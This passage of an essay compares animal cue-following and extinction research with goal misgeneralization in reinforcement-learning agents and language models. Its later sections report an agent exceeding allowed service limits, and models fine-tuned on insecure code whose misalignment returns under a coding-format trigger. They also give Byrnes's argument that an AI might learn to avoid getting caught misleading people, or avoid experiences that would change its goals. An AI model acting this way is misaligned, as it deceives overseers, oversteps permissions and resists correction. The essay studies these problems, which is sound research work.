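In Lesaint's simulations of the conflicting pigeon studies, the persistent 1969 birds (ω = 0.9) are sign-trackers, while P19 and the 2006 birds (ω = 0.2) are goal-trackers.

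Luck alone is very unlikely to have sorted the birds this way. If P19 was the only one of 13 birds to stop in 1969, and all 12 stopped in 2006, then 12 of the 25 birds persisted, and every one of them was in the earlier study. If the two studies had divided one mixed flock at random, the probability of this would be

$$\frac{\binom{13}{12}}{\binom{25}{12}} = \frac{13}{5{,}200{,}300}$$

or about one in 400,000. The calculation is rough, because "persisting" is a matter of degree and the 2006 figures are averages. But it means that the two flocks would have to come from systematically different populations. That is possible, since rats from different suppliers, and even from different colonies of one supplier, differ in their mix of types. Whether pigeons do is unknown.

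The rival explanation is that similar birds behaved differently because the experiments differed in what a peck did to the light and in the birds' earlier training. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* accepts that procedure may be part of the answer. Its model can't properly test the effect of earlier training, because its simulated birds eventually behave the same way whatever values they start with, which does not seem to be true of real pigeons.

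Keefer and colleagues' results in rats are another reason to doubt that training history explains the conflict. Long training drew the rats towards the lever. If pigeons are similar, the most heavily trained birds in the 2006 study should have been especially persistent, but they were not.

Results from other species don't settle why some individuals follow the cue. Guinea pigs on an omission schedule moved from the cue to the place where food arrived, as goal-trackers would. Of four squirrel monkeys, only one kept pressing a key that cancelled food, and only in the early sessions. The monkeys may all have been goal-trackers, or they may have pressed little because pressing a key is quite unlike the way a monkey eats, whereas a pigeon pecks both keys and grain. A low weight could describe their behaviour in either case, but it would not explain it.

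To separate the two accounts, researchers could take pigeons from one supplier, measure how much each bird prefers the key to the feeder while pecking is harmless, and randomly assign the birds to the 1969 or the 2006 procedure. If the individual matters most, the earlier preference should predict which birds persist under both procedures, whereas the two groups should differ regardless of earlier preference if the procedure matters most.

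### What counts as an individual in machine learning

Two training runs that differ only in their *training seed* are the closest counterpart to two rats from the same colony. The seed is the random starting point of a run, and it usually sets the network's initial parameters and the order or choice of training examples. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, loosely compare the first to an animal's genes and the second to its environment. A difference in architecture is more like a difference between species, and the order of training tasks is more like a life history.

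Life history affected the preferences of the maze agents that Brown and Young trained on one or two target objects. Their full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 88% of clear cases, compared with 77% for a version given only the last training stage and 87% for one given both stages but not their order.

Chance also matters, more for some networks than for others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training a smaller and a larger version of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences meant the same. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Much of the smaller model's spread came from which questions happened to be in the test. Without that effect, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08 points,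 a tenfold difference. Rats are often classified into types on only 25 or 50 trials, so some of the apparent differences between them may also come from the limited test.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the lever task, all the rats get the same food, so we can't tell from their success which of them are drawn to the lever. Models can likewise differ in ways that their success in training doesn't show.

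McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

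The copies had all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of a small final part and the random grouping of examples during training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used grammar and another that did little more than compare the words in the two sentences, a proxy that usually works on ordinary questions. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the groups lay in separate *basins*, regions of low-error parameter settings separated by settings with higher error. The division is therefore more than a cut-off on a scale, which the lever score cannot show for rats.

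These models classify sentences and don't pursue anything, so they provide evidence about proxies and only indirectly about goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for the same effect in agents. They simplified the maze in which Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed. They tested each agent in 1,000 mazes with two objects. A competent agent reached an object in about four steps, while an agent moving at random took 96.

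Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many went for the line and others for the gem. Most were as skilled as before.

Part of the reason is how the agents process colour. An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training favours neither. On black backgrounds, agents choosing between a red line and a green line split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. That choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how often the same agents chose the gem over the red line, so an apparent preference for colour or shape is partly a preference for one channel. Channel preference doesn't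 explain everything, because agents trained on a pure red line, visible in only one channel, still split between a yellow line and a red gem, a result Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain.

The original test was flawed because the agent sees a shrunken image of the maze, and shrinking it made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agent's 89% preference for the gem is therefore weaker evidence about colour and shape than it seems.

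Some goals were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### What one run can show

Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds. The later results don't contradict this, since most of the 100 agents also chose the gem over the red line. The agents' choices diverged only when the line was green. Agents that behave alike in one test may still have learned different things, just as two rats that press the same lever may behave differently once the food loses its value.

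Even within a single test, a few matching runs leave a lot of room for exceptions. If a share $q$ of all possible runs would pursue a different object, the probability that $n$ runs contain none of them is

$$(1-q)^n$$

When no exceptions have appeared, the largest share of exceptions that can't reasonably be ruled out is the share that would give a 5% chance of seeing none. That share is 95% after one run, 63% after three, 26% after ten, and about 3% after 100. To have a 95% chance of seeing an exception that occurs once in 500 runs, researchers would need about 1,500 runs.

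More runs help only if the test separates the goal from the proxy. In two of the games Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, every training method scored well on levels where the goal and proxy coincided, including methods whose agents followed the proxy on other levels.

The work on rats suggests a way to run such comparisons. Researchers would train many agents with the same method, then have each one choose between objects that appeared together in training, using several such pairs. They would publish the full distribution of choices as well as the average, and check whether an agent's choice in one test predicts its choice in another. They would also repeat the tests later in training, because Keefer and colleagues' rats changed what they approached while their reward stayed the same. This many runs would be too expensive for the largest AI models, so a finding about what such a model pursues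 would describe only that one model, and training it again from another seed could give a different result.

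## What makes animals and people stop

Experimenters have tried to end cue-following by withholding the reward altogether, cancelling it after a response, offering something harmless to approach, and using punishment. Each procedure gives the learner different information about the cue, so animals that stop under different procedures may have learned different things.

| Procedure | What the learner experiences | What it can still expect from the cue |
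|---|---|---|
| Withholding all reward (extinction) | Nothing follows the cue, whatever the learner does | Nothing here and now, though reward might return at another time or place |
| Cancelling reward after a response (omission) | Reward follows the cue except after that response | Reward, on every trial if it holds back |
| Offering a harmless target | Contact with one object loses the reward, and contact with another does not | Reward, with something safe to approach in the meantime |
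| Punishment | A response brings pain or loss | Reward, if the experimenter still provides it |

Experimenters can also simply tell people that the rules have changed, which they can't do with a rat.

### Withholding all reward

In *Rats that sign-track are resistant to Pavlovian but not instrumental extinction*, Ahrens, Singer and colleagues (2016) sorted rats with the lever task and then stopped delivering pellets. The goal-trackers changed their behaviour much faster than the sign-trackers. In two further experiments, periods with and without pellets alternated within a session, with a signal marking which was which. The goal-trackers learned the difference sooner and responded to it more accurately.

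A fourth experiment used the same alternation in a task where the rats had to work for their food, and the two types did equally well. Sign-trackers can therefore notice that food has stopped coming and adjust. Their persistence seems specific to cues that have become attractive.

The fourth experiment tested whether rats could tell good periods from bad ones, which is easier than giving up a response permanently. Fitzpatrick, Geary and colleagues (2019) ran full extinction in both kinds of task in *Sign-tracking behavior is difficult to extinguish and resistant to multiple cognitive enhancers*. One set of rats went through extinction with a lever that had signalled food, and a separate set with an action that had earned a reward. Sign-trackers were again slow to stop only in the Pavlovian task.

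These comparisons use sign-trackers' visits to the lever and goal-trackers' visits to the food cup, so they don't measure the same behaviour in both. A goal-tracker also has its head at the cup when the food fails to arrive, which may help it learn sooner. But brain recordings show a similar difference. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* reports that cells in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, took longer to stop responding to the lever in sign-trackers. Between the sixth and tenth unrewarded trials, sign-trackers also tended to reach the lever sooner than goal-trackers reached the cup. The study used few rats, and the differences in behaviour were not statistically significant (p = 0.1).

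Resistance to extinction delays stopping, but the delay can be fairly short. Townsend and Smith put 20 rats through extinction, and the rats pressed the lever about 11 fewer times per minute with each session. By the fifth session, after roughly a hundred lever presentations without food, they spent nearly all of each ten-second presentation on other things. Sex may also affect how quickly rats stop. In *Sex differences in extinction of Pavlovian food cues*, Lafferty, Parsons and colleagues found that female rats resisted extinction more than males, especially in the setting where they had been trained.

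#### Drugs that might help

Some therapists treat addiction by showing patients drug-related cues without the drug, so a way to speed up extinction would be useful. Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave rats sodium butyrate, D-cycloserine or a growth factor after extinction training. All three were supposed to strengthen learning, but none made a difference. Such substances can only strengthen what a session has taught, so they may have failed because sign-trackers learn little from an unrewarded lever. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

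Another drug, ketamine, did reduce sign-tracking. In his doctoral thesis, *The Functional Neurocircuitry of Sign-tracking Behavior*, Fitzpatrick (2019) gave rats a single dose too small to anaesthetise them. For a long time afterwards, sign-trackers approached the lever less and the food cup more. The dose did not affect conditioned reinforcement, the lever's power to act as a reward in itself. The drug may therefore have weakened the approach to the cue without making the cue less valuable.

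Preventing sign-tracking may be easier than removing it. In the same thesis, a prolonged stressor and damage to part of the hippocampus each made rats less likely to develop sign-tracking, but neither reduced it in rats that had already learned it.

### What extinction leaves behind

An animal that has stopped responding has usually not lost what it learned. *HDAC inhibitors as cognitive enhancers in fear, anxiety and trauma therapy*, a review, describes the evidence from rodents that have learned to fear a tone because a shock follows it. Presenting the tone without the shock generally creates a new memory that suppresses the old one. The fear can return in three circumstances:

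- *Spontaneous recovery*: a long time passes before the animal hears the tone again.
- *Renewal*: the animal hears the tone outside the place where extinction happened.
- *Reinstatement*: the animal receives an unexpected shock or some other stress.

The animal does not experience the tone and the shock together again in any of these cases, so the returning fear must come from the original learning.

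Learned actions return in similar ways. Lay and Khoo describe two more ways in a review of animal experiments on relapse to drug use. In *rapid reacquisition*, the animal quickly resumes the old response when the drug becomes available again. In *resurgence*, the old response comes back when an alternative response is no longer rewarded.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested rats for spontaneous recovery and reinstatement after extinction. Sign-trackers, which had been slower to stop, were more prone to spontaneous recovery than goal-trackers. One reason could be that extinction had been less complete in the sign-trackers.

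The rule for a cue's value, introduced earlier for the pigeon's key, can't produce any of these effects. With a learning rate of 0.2, twenty unrewarded trials reduce a value of 0.89 to about 0.01, and nothing in the rule restores it overnight or in another room. The rule also implies that relearning should take as long as the original learning.

A small change to the rule would help. Suppose the animal keeps an excitatory value $E$, which extinction leaves alone, and learns a separate inhibitory value $I$ while the reward is missing. The strength of its response is then

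$$E - cI$$

where $c$, between 0 and 1, is how closely the present time and place match those of extinction. Let $E$ be 0.9, and let $I$ grow to 0.9 as well. At the end of extinction $c$ is 1, so the strength is 0 and the animal seems to have forgotten the cue. If $c$ drops to 0.7 after a few weeks, the strength is 0.27. In an unfamiliar room where $c$ is only 0.2, it is 0.72, most of the original level. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a test in the extinction chamber is a poor guide to what the animal will do elsewhere.

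### Cancelling the reward

Under omission the lever still predicts food, so a rat needs only to avoid pressing it.

Townsend, Amaya and colleagues (2023), in *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible*, ran two omission experiments with 18 rats each, using a stock in which nearly all rats become sign-trackers. The procedure was almost the same as in Townsend and Smith's study, but omission lasted seven sessions instead of five. Over those sessions, the rats gradually pressed less and collected more pellets.

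The researchers also watched videos of six trials from each of several sessions and noted what the rat was doing every other second. The rats bit and grabbed the lever less, but they still sniffed it and turned towards it. Townsend and colleagues cite earlier studies with the same result, including one by Chang and Smith from 2016, in which rats mostly stopped pressing the lever under omission but continued to direct other behaviour at it.

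Press counts made the change look larger than it was. In Townsend and Smith's chambers, the lever registered a press only if the rat pushed it with at least 25 grams of force, so a rat that kept its nose against the lever scored zero, just like one that had lost interest. The problem is worst under omission, where pressing loses the rat its food, because the equipment doesn't record any gentler contact that replaces pressing.

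Townsend and Smith compared omission with extinction, and the difference between the groups showed only in the videos. Presses fell by about seven a minute per session under omission and 11 under extinction, with overlapping margins of error. The standard sign-tracking score could also overstate a rat's interest in the lever, because after extinction a rat that pressed only once or twice in a session and never visited the cup could still count as a sign-tracker.

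Rough handling didn't always trigger the lever. Among the 20 rats on omission, how intensely a rat behaved was almost unrelated to how many pellets it lost (rank correlation −0.09).

The same doubt applies to pigeons. Pecking nearly stopped in the experiments by Powell and Kelly and by Sanabria and colleagues, but a peck count can't show whether the birds still approached the key. Pecking determines how much grain a bird loses, but its decline is weaker evidence that the light had stopped attracting the birds.

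The rats' attraction to the lever also continued to cost them some food, because presses became rarer but never stopped entirely.

#### A harmless way to follow the cue

Sniffing gives a rat a harmless way to approach the lever, much as the second key gave Williams and Williams's pigeons a harmless place to peck. In both cases the animals reduced the response that lost them food while still following a cue.

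Resurgence suggests a risk in this approach. If the harmless alternative is later no longer rewarded, the old response may return, because the animal never learned that the original cue was worthless. When the keys' roles were swapped, the pigeons did go back to a key they had abandoned, but that key had become harmless, so this doesn't show that they would go back to a key that still cancelled food.

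#### Changing how fast rats adjust

Townsend and colleagues also altered how quickly rats changed their behaviour. Before each of the first five omission sessions, they infused some rats' nucleus accumbens with a drug that blocked one of two types of receptor for acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. Compared with untreated rats, those with blocked nicotinic receptors kept up their original, vigorous response for longer, while those with blocked muscarinic receptors switched to gentler contact sooner.

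Blocking nicotinic receptors had a different effect once the rats had learned the omission rule. The treated rats then paid less attention to the lever and more to the place where food arrived. The drug first delayed this shift and later increased it, so it can't simply have made the lever more or less attractive throughout.

### Punishment

Withholding a reward leaves the animal no worse off than if it had done nothing. Punishment adds a harm, but this may not stop the behaviour faster, because the cue can still predict reward and the harm may change how the animal responds to the cue.

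Fitzpatrick's thesis cites a 2013 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which sign-trackers sought drug cues despite adverse consequences. He cautions that such differences between sign-trackers and goal-trackers appeared after rats had short periods of access to cocaine, and that the two types did not differ on measures of addiction-like behaviour after a more prolonged schedule. Enough exposure to a drug may make either type persistent.

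Punishing one response can also increase another. *Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat* describes a rat model of obsessive–compulsive disorder. Rats could "check" by pressing a lever that turned on a cue showing which of the other levers currently gave a reward. When the researchers began to punish wrong choices with shocks, all the rats checked more, which was sensible because the cue helped them avoid mistakes.

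The shocks had increased the rats' checking, which brought them into contact with a cue. When the shocks stopped, goal-trackers and control rats soon returned to their usual amount of checking, but sign-trackers continued at a high rate. The cue may have been rewarding in itself for sign-trackers, or checking may have become a habit more quickly in them than in the others. But the shocks were for wrong choices, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an animal is shocked for approaching the cue itself.

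### A colour that draws the eye

Human attention provides a close counterpart to the omission schedule. *The effect of reward and punishment on the extinction of attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Ariza and González, 2025) reviews a series of experiments that began with one by Le Pelley and colleagues in 2015. People had to find a diamond among circles, and the colour of one circle signalled how large a reward was available. In one version, people's eyes were drawn to the circle that signalled a large reward even though looking at it cancelled the reward.

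Pearson and colleagues later told participants that looking at this circle would lose them the reward, but the effect persisted, so ignorance of the rule can't explain it.

Pearson and Le Pelley also ran a group whose rewards did not depend on where they looked. Each member received the same sequence of rewards and omissions as someone in the usual task. The colour distracted this group more than it distracted people in the usual task. Like Schwartz and Williams's pigeons with red and white keys, people respond less to a cue when responding loses them rewards, but they don't stop. Pearson and Le Pelley suggest that people can suppress their attention only after the colour has begun to attract it. An eye movement also leaves much less time to hold back a response than a key that stays lit for six seconds.

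#### When the colour stops paying

Garre-Frutos and colleagues measured the distraction by reaction time. Participants found the diamond and reported whether the line inside it was horizontal or vertical. A correct answer earned 0.1 points for every millisecond under one second, and one circle colour multiplied the points by ten. The coloured circle was never the target, so the best strategy was to ignore it.

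In the first experiment, with 103 people, correct answers took 731 milliseconds on average when the high-value colour, which signalled the bonus, was present and 702 when a low-value colour was. At the slower speed, a person would earn about 269 points on a high-value trial, roughly a tenth less than the 298 they would earn at the faster speed.

After 288 trials, Garre-Frutos and colleagues told participants that the high-value colour no longer brought extra points, and for the next 288 trials all colours earned the same points. An earlier experiment had removed all points in the second half, and the distraction had lasted throughout. But removing all points had also removed the participants' reason to answer quickly, so this time the researchers cancelled only the bonus.

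In the first experiment, a wrong answer lost as many points as a correct one would have earned. In the second, with 111 people, a wrong answer earned nothing. The table shows how much longer people took when the high-value colour was present than when a low-value colour was present.

| | End of training | Just after the announcement | End of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors lose points | 35 ms | 24 ms | 21 ms |
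| Errors earn nothing | 25 ms | 18 ms | 5 ms |

Telling people that the bonus had ended reduced the distraction by at most about a third, and the reduction in the second experiment was not statistically significant. People who knew that the colour was now worthless needed experience before it stopped slowing them down, and those who could lose points were still slower after 288 trials. The 5-millisecond slowing that remained in the second experiment could be due to chance.

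Garre-Frutos and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than punishment protecting the cue from extinction. A mistake on a bonus trial lost ten times as many points as usual, so people may have learned to slow down whenever they saw the high-value colour, and kept doing so out of caution after the bonus had gone. Accuracy supports this account. People made fewer errors when errors lost points, and the high-value colour made them less accurate during training only in the reward-only experiment. If caution is the explanation, part of the 21 milliseconds reflects a strategy rather than attraction to the colour.

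Another possibility is that a colour linked to both large gains and large losses attracts more attention because its outcomes are less predictable. The experiments can't separate these explanations. The evidence that punishment slowed the decline is also mixed. The two groups clearly differed at the end, but their rates of decline over the whole extinction phase did not differ significantly, and the group that could lose points had started with a larger effect.

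People also had little to gain by overcoming the distraction. Once the bonus had gone, the 21-millisecond delay lost them about two points out of nearly 40, whereas a pigeon that pecks under omission loses the whole reward. A small bias can last because it reduces the reward so little.

The distraction lasted longer in some people than in others, as it does in rats. In the reward-only experiment, it persisted more in people who said they tended to act rashly when in a very good mood. The correlation was weak (0.24), and it did not appear when people lost points for errors. A person's results also agree poorly across repeated tests, so this task can't yet sort people into lasting types.

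## What makes trained agents stop

Trainers can sometimes prevent an agent from learning a wrong goal by including a few training situations in which that goal fails. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels and left it at the right-hand end in the rest. This greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares of random levels reduced it further.

The mouse needed much more variation in training before it stopped favouring the corner of the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within top-right regions ranging from size 1, a single square, to size 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

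The two proxies probably differ in how much reward an agent loses by following them. An agent that runs past a coin halfway along a level gets no reward. A mouse that heads for the corner when the cheese is three squares away from it needs only a short detour at the end. Training can therefore put little pressure on the mouse to change its route, even if the cheese misses the exact corner in nearly every maze.

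### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training maximises average reward, which is why a proxy that fails in only 1% of levels can survive it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on *regret* instead, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a level. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

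where $V$ is the expected reward. If the best possible reward is 1 and a proxy-following agent gets nothing when the proxy fails, its regret is 1 in every such level, however rare these levels are. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to make that worst case as small as possible. An adversary facing this agent would pick only levels where the proxy fails, so an average loss of 0.01 becomes a loss of 1.

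Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each kind of training. Both theorems allow for imperfect training, which may stop at any policy whose score is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The first theorem concerns average reward. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that reveal the proxy's failure, $\beta$ the share in deployment, and $C$ an amount of reward that an agent can lose in each such level by pursuing the proxy. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ in training, which counts as good enough, but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ there. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training could lose more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

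According to the second theorem, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward in deployment. In the example, such a policy would lose at most 0.01. The guarantee holds only if the adversary can choose any level the agent might later meet and the reward is correct in all of them. The simple form of the guarantee also requires that the agent can see the whole level.

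#### What the experiments found

Real adversaries are less thorough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that store levels and return to those with the highest estimated regret. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels. The researchers compared both methods with ordinary training in three grid games, varying the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

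With ordinary training, agents in a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner kept following the corner proxy until about 10% of levels had the cheese somewhere else. The figure was also about 10% in Keys and Chests. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish that served as the proxy, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The regret-based methods usually worked with fewer revealing levels. When 1% of levels were revealing, all of these methods produced cheese-seeking agents in the corner maze. They did so by repeating these levels, which made them much more common in training than in the original mix. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best score for each level, it worked in all three games at every share of revealing levels above zero.

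Outside a small game, nobody knows the best possible score. The practical version of ACCEL instead used the highest score any earlier attempt had reached in the same level, and in Keys and Chests it did worse than ordinary training. Levels with few chests rarely gave a high score by chance, so the best score on record was too low and the agent's regret looked small. The method also had no useful level to replay when no training level revealed the failure, unless its edits could create one that did.

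A shortage of trials that separate following the cue from getting food can't explain why some pigeons keep pecking under omission, because every omission trial separates the two. Minimax regret addresses goals that persist because they rarely reduce reward, which is the usual situation in trained agents.

### When an old choice stops paying

Correcting an agent that has already learned a proxy requires situations in which the proxy and the goal differ. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, paused a maze agent's training after two thirds of its 75 million steps. They showed GPT-4 samples of the agent's behaviour, and in 80% of queries it answered that cheese and position were impossible to tell apart. GPT-4 then compared pairs of the agent's runs in mazes with the cheese in random places. They trained a reward model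 on these preferences and used it for the last third of training, in the original mazes.

This improved the agent's performance with randomly placed cheese when the training region was size 2 to 7 or 9, most of all at size 4. It didn't help at size 1, because the cheese was always in the corner, so even a reward model that penalised ignoring the cheese would never have applied that penalty.

Brown and Young found that features of an old target stayed attractive after training on a new one, but the old target was absent during that training. Their model suggests that leaving it in the maze, unrewarded, would help weaken the attraction. When a second object is present, the model is fitted to raise the probability of reaching the target instead of that object, which lowers the value of any feature only the other object has. In the real mazes, the agent lost 0.1 points for each extra step, so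 a detour to the old target would also have reduced its reward.

#### A card that lost its value

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, followed an agent through a change its trainers had not designed. The agent, SpireZero, plays *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting a series of battles. The game's developers regularly change the rules, and the researchers could reverse any single change.

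One update made a card called Forgotten Ritual much less useful. The card had given the player energy whenever it was played, but afterwards it did so only if the player had removed another card from the fight in the same turn. The agent had been taking the card at three of every four opportunities. As training continued, that rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. The agent recovered from the update in three to five hours of training, about 3% of the experience needed to learn from scratch.

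Wang and colleagues then restored the card's original rule. The agent had 156 chances to take the card and never took it. With further training, it ignored the card for roughly another 200 million decisions, and needed 400 to 500 million to return to about half its old rate of taking it. The recovery began only because the game occasionally put a copy in the agent's hand during a fight.

In animals, by contrast, an old response often returns quickly after extinction. The agent learned only from options it tried, so once it had dropped the card, it had almost no chance to discover that the card was good again. It may also have had little to gain from the card, because after retraining it won as often under the old rules as the agent trained only under them. It had evidently found an equally good way to play without the card.

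The result is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can completely remove a well-practised choice. It is weaker evidence about cues, because taking the card had earned the agent its reward, as running right had in CoinRun. Trial counts also don't allow a fair comparison with pigeons, because the agent had far more trials than any bird. A game takes several hundred decisions, so 35 million decisions is on the order of a hundred thousand games.

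How a task changes also matters. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares three learning algorithms that kept learning after a sudden switch in the task. When the switch flipped the sign of the reward, all three ended with scores close to the maximum of 1. When it reversed the agent's observations instead, A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, reached only 0.326, while the other two stayed near 1. At least in these small tasks, agents could reverse what they pursued if they kept learning.

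#### Longer training and slower change

Overtrained mice keep pressing a lever after the rule has changed, and Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent that becomes inflexible in a similar way. It has two networks. The control network chooses the actions, while a simpler default network learns to imitate it. Training rewards the control network for earning reward and penalises it for departing from the default:

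$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \alpha\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \text{complexity of } \pi_0$$

Here $\pi$ is the control policy, $\pi_0$ is the default policy, and $D$ measures how much they differ. The symbol $\alpha$ now stands for the size of the penalty.

In the first phase, which lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials, pressing a lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and "leisure" always gave 0.1. Pressing then gave no reward for 750 trials. In an omission version, leisure gave 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability during these trials, so not pressing now earned the reward that pressing used to earn. Moskovitz and colleagues present results for the other version, in which leisure still gave 0.1. The longer the agent had trained beforehand, the more it pressed at the end of the 750 trials. Removing the default network weakened this effect, much as silencing the dorsolateral striatum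 made overtrained mice flexible again.

A calculation shows why omission should be easier for such an agent to learn. For a single choice with a fixed default, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\alpha}$$

where $r(a)$ is the average reward for action $a$. Suppose the default presses on 95% of trials, and take the paper's $\alpha$ of 0.1. If leisure pays 0.1 and pressing nothing, the control network should press on 87% of trials. Under omission, leisure pays 0.6 on average, and pressing should drop below 5%. The habit survives when the better option is only slightly better.

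Even in the first case, the habit wouldn't last forever. The default keeps imitating the control network, so both drift towards leisure. If the default fully copied the new policy each time, pressing would fall from 87% to 72%, then 49%, then 26%. Pressing would stay at 87% only if the default never changed. This matters for language models because their trainers commonly penalise departures from a reference model in a similar way, as *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* notes.

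Long training doesn't make every agent rigid. After a real update to the card game, a SpireZero network trained on 3.5 billion decisions adapted no more slowly than a fresh network that had copied its behaviour. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their unusually small learning steps. An early agent trained with larger steps had lost much of its ability to learn.

### Correction that holds only in some settings

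Behaviour that seems to have disappeared may return when the situation resembles the original training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without warning the user, which earlier work had found also makes models lie and give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation.

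The models could now seem well behaved on the usual test questions. But when the researchers asked the same questions and told the models to format their answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, they misbehaved again, even after 10,000 corrective examples.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar effect. When 20% of the examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions with the coding format and to fewer than 0.4% without it. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. One model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

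The pattern resembles renewal in animals, in which fear returns outside the place where it was extinguished. Training on conversations taught the models how to behave in conversation, but none of their corrective examples looked like coding tasks. The comparison doesn't extend to cues that predict reward, since these models learned by imitating examples and earned no reward. Dubiński and colleagues note that such corrective methods lower the rate of misbehaviour even when a trigger is present, so they are still useful.

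Two differences may explain why the old behaviour returned in the language models but not in SpireZero. SpireZero's retraining covered the choice that had stopped being beneficial, whereas the conversations used to retrain the language models did not include coding tasks. A learner also has to recognise the old setting before it can return to its old behaviour there. A request for Python code is easy to recognise, but SpireZero may have been unable to detect that the card had been restored until it tried the card.

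Agents can also learn to distinguish between settings in a way their trainers want. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent could do more work by using a software service beyond a set limit. Each task had one version in which this broke the rules and another in which the agent had permission. Training for task success alone raised the share of attempts that broke the rules from 27.1% to 75%. With safety training, the share was 8.3%, and the agent still used the extra access in 93.8% of attempts when it had permission.

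Safety training was less successful when the agent had already learned to break the rules. The agent then committed fewer profitable violations than one that continued with task training, but it still committed some. Each percentage comes from only 48 attempts.

### Too little updating and too much

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes why letting an agent learn indefinitely can create new problems even if it removes a wrong goal. The essay concerns a hypothetical future AI with separate systems for learning facts and for learning what to want. The second system gradually fits the AI's desires to its reward. Stopping it too early may leave in place a goal that went along with reward in training, while letting it continue may lead the AI to want whatever the reward function scores highly, even when the score is a mistake.

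*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes such a mistake in the Atari game Private Eye. The agent had to jump up to a window and catch a suspect. Instead, it moved back and forth below the window, collecting points from a flawed learned reward, as the agent on its ladder in Montezuma's Revenge did. More training on the same reward would have strengthened this behaviour.

Byrnes doubts that there is a moment to stop training that would avoid both problems. Early stopping works in statistics when a learner picks up the true pattern before the noise, but an AI may learn the wrong goal first. For example, "don't get caught misleading people" is no more complicated than "don't mislead people", and it is more closely tied to what people visibly react to. An AI trained on those reactions could start with the goal of not getting caught and at no point in training have the goal of not misleading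 people.

Byrnes considers selective updating more promising, and gives human compassion as an example. On this account, people learn what others feel mainly when others are present, and the brain stops revising that knowledge when they are absent. So people who never see a distant victim suffer don't gradually learn that harming the victim is harmless. Selective updating would also preserve a mistaken desire. Even a good desire might be hard to apply to unforeseen situations, because a concept such as human flourishing has no precise boundaries.

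An agent can also limit its own updating. Byrnes avoids cigarettes so as not to start wanting them, and an AI that understood its training could avoid experiences that would change its goals. SpireZero had no such plan when it refused the restored card, but it still couldn't learn from a card it never tried.

The dilemma depends on the reward being flawed. In CoinRun the reward was correct, so more training with the coin in varied places could only help. But minimax regret training selects rare situations, where often nobody has checked the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in those situations but acknowledge that it may be wrong in practice. If it is wrong, an adversary could select the levels in which the agent learns to exploit the error.

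### An omission test for trained agents

None of these experiments puts an agent in the pigeon's situation, where a cue keeps predicting reward but the agent's response cancels that reward. Such a test would take little compute in a small simulated room. The numbers below are illustrative.

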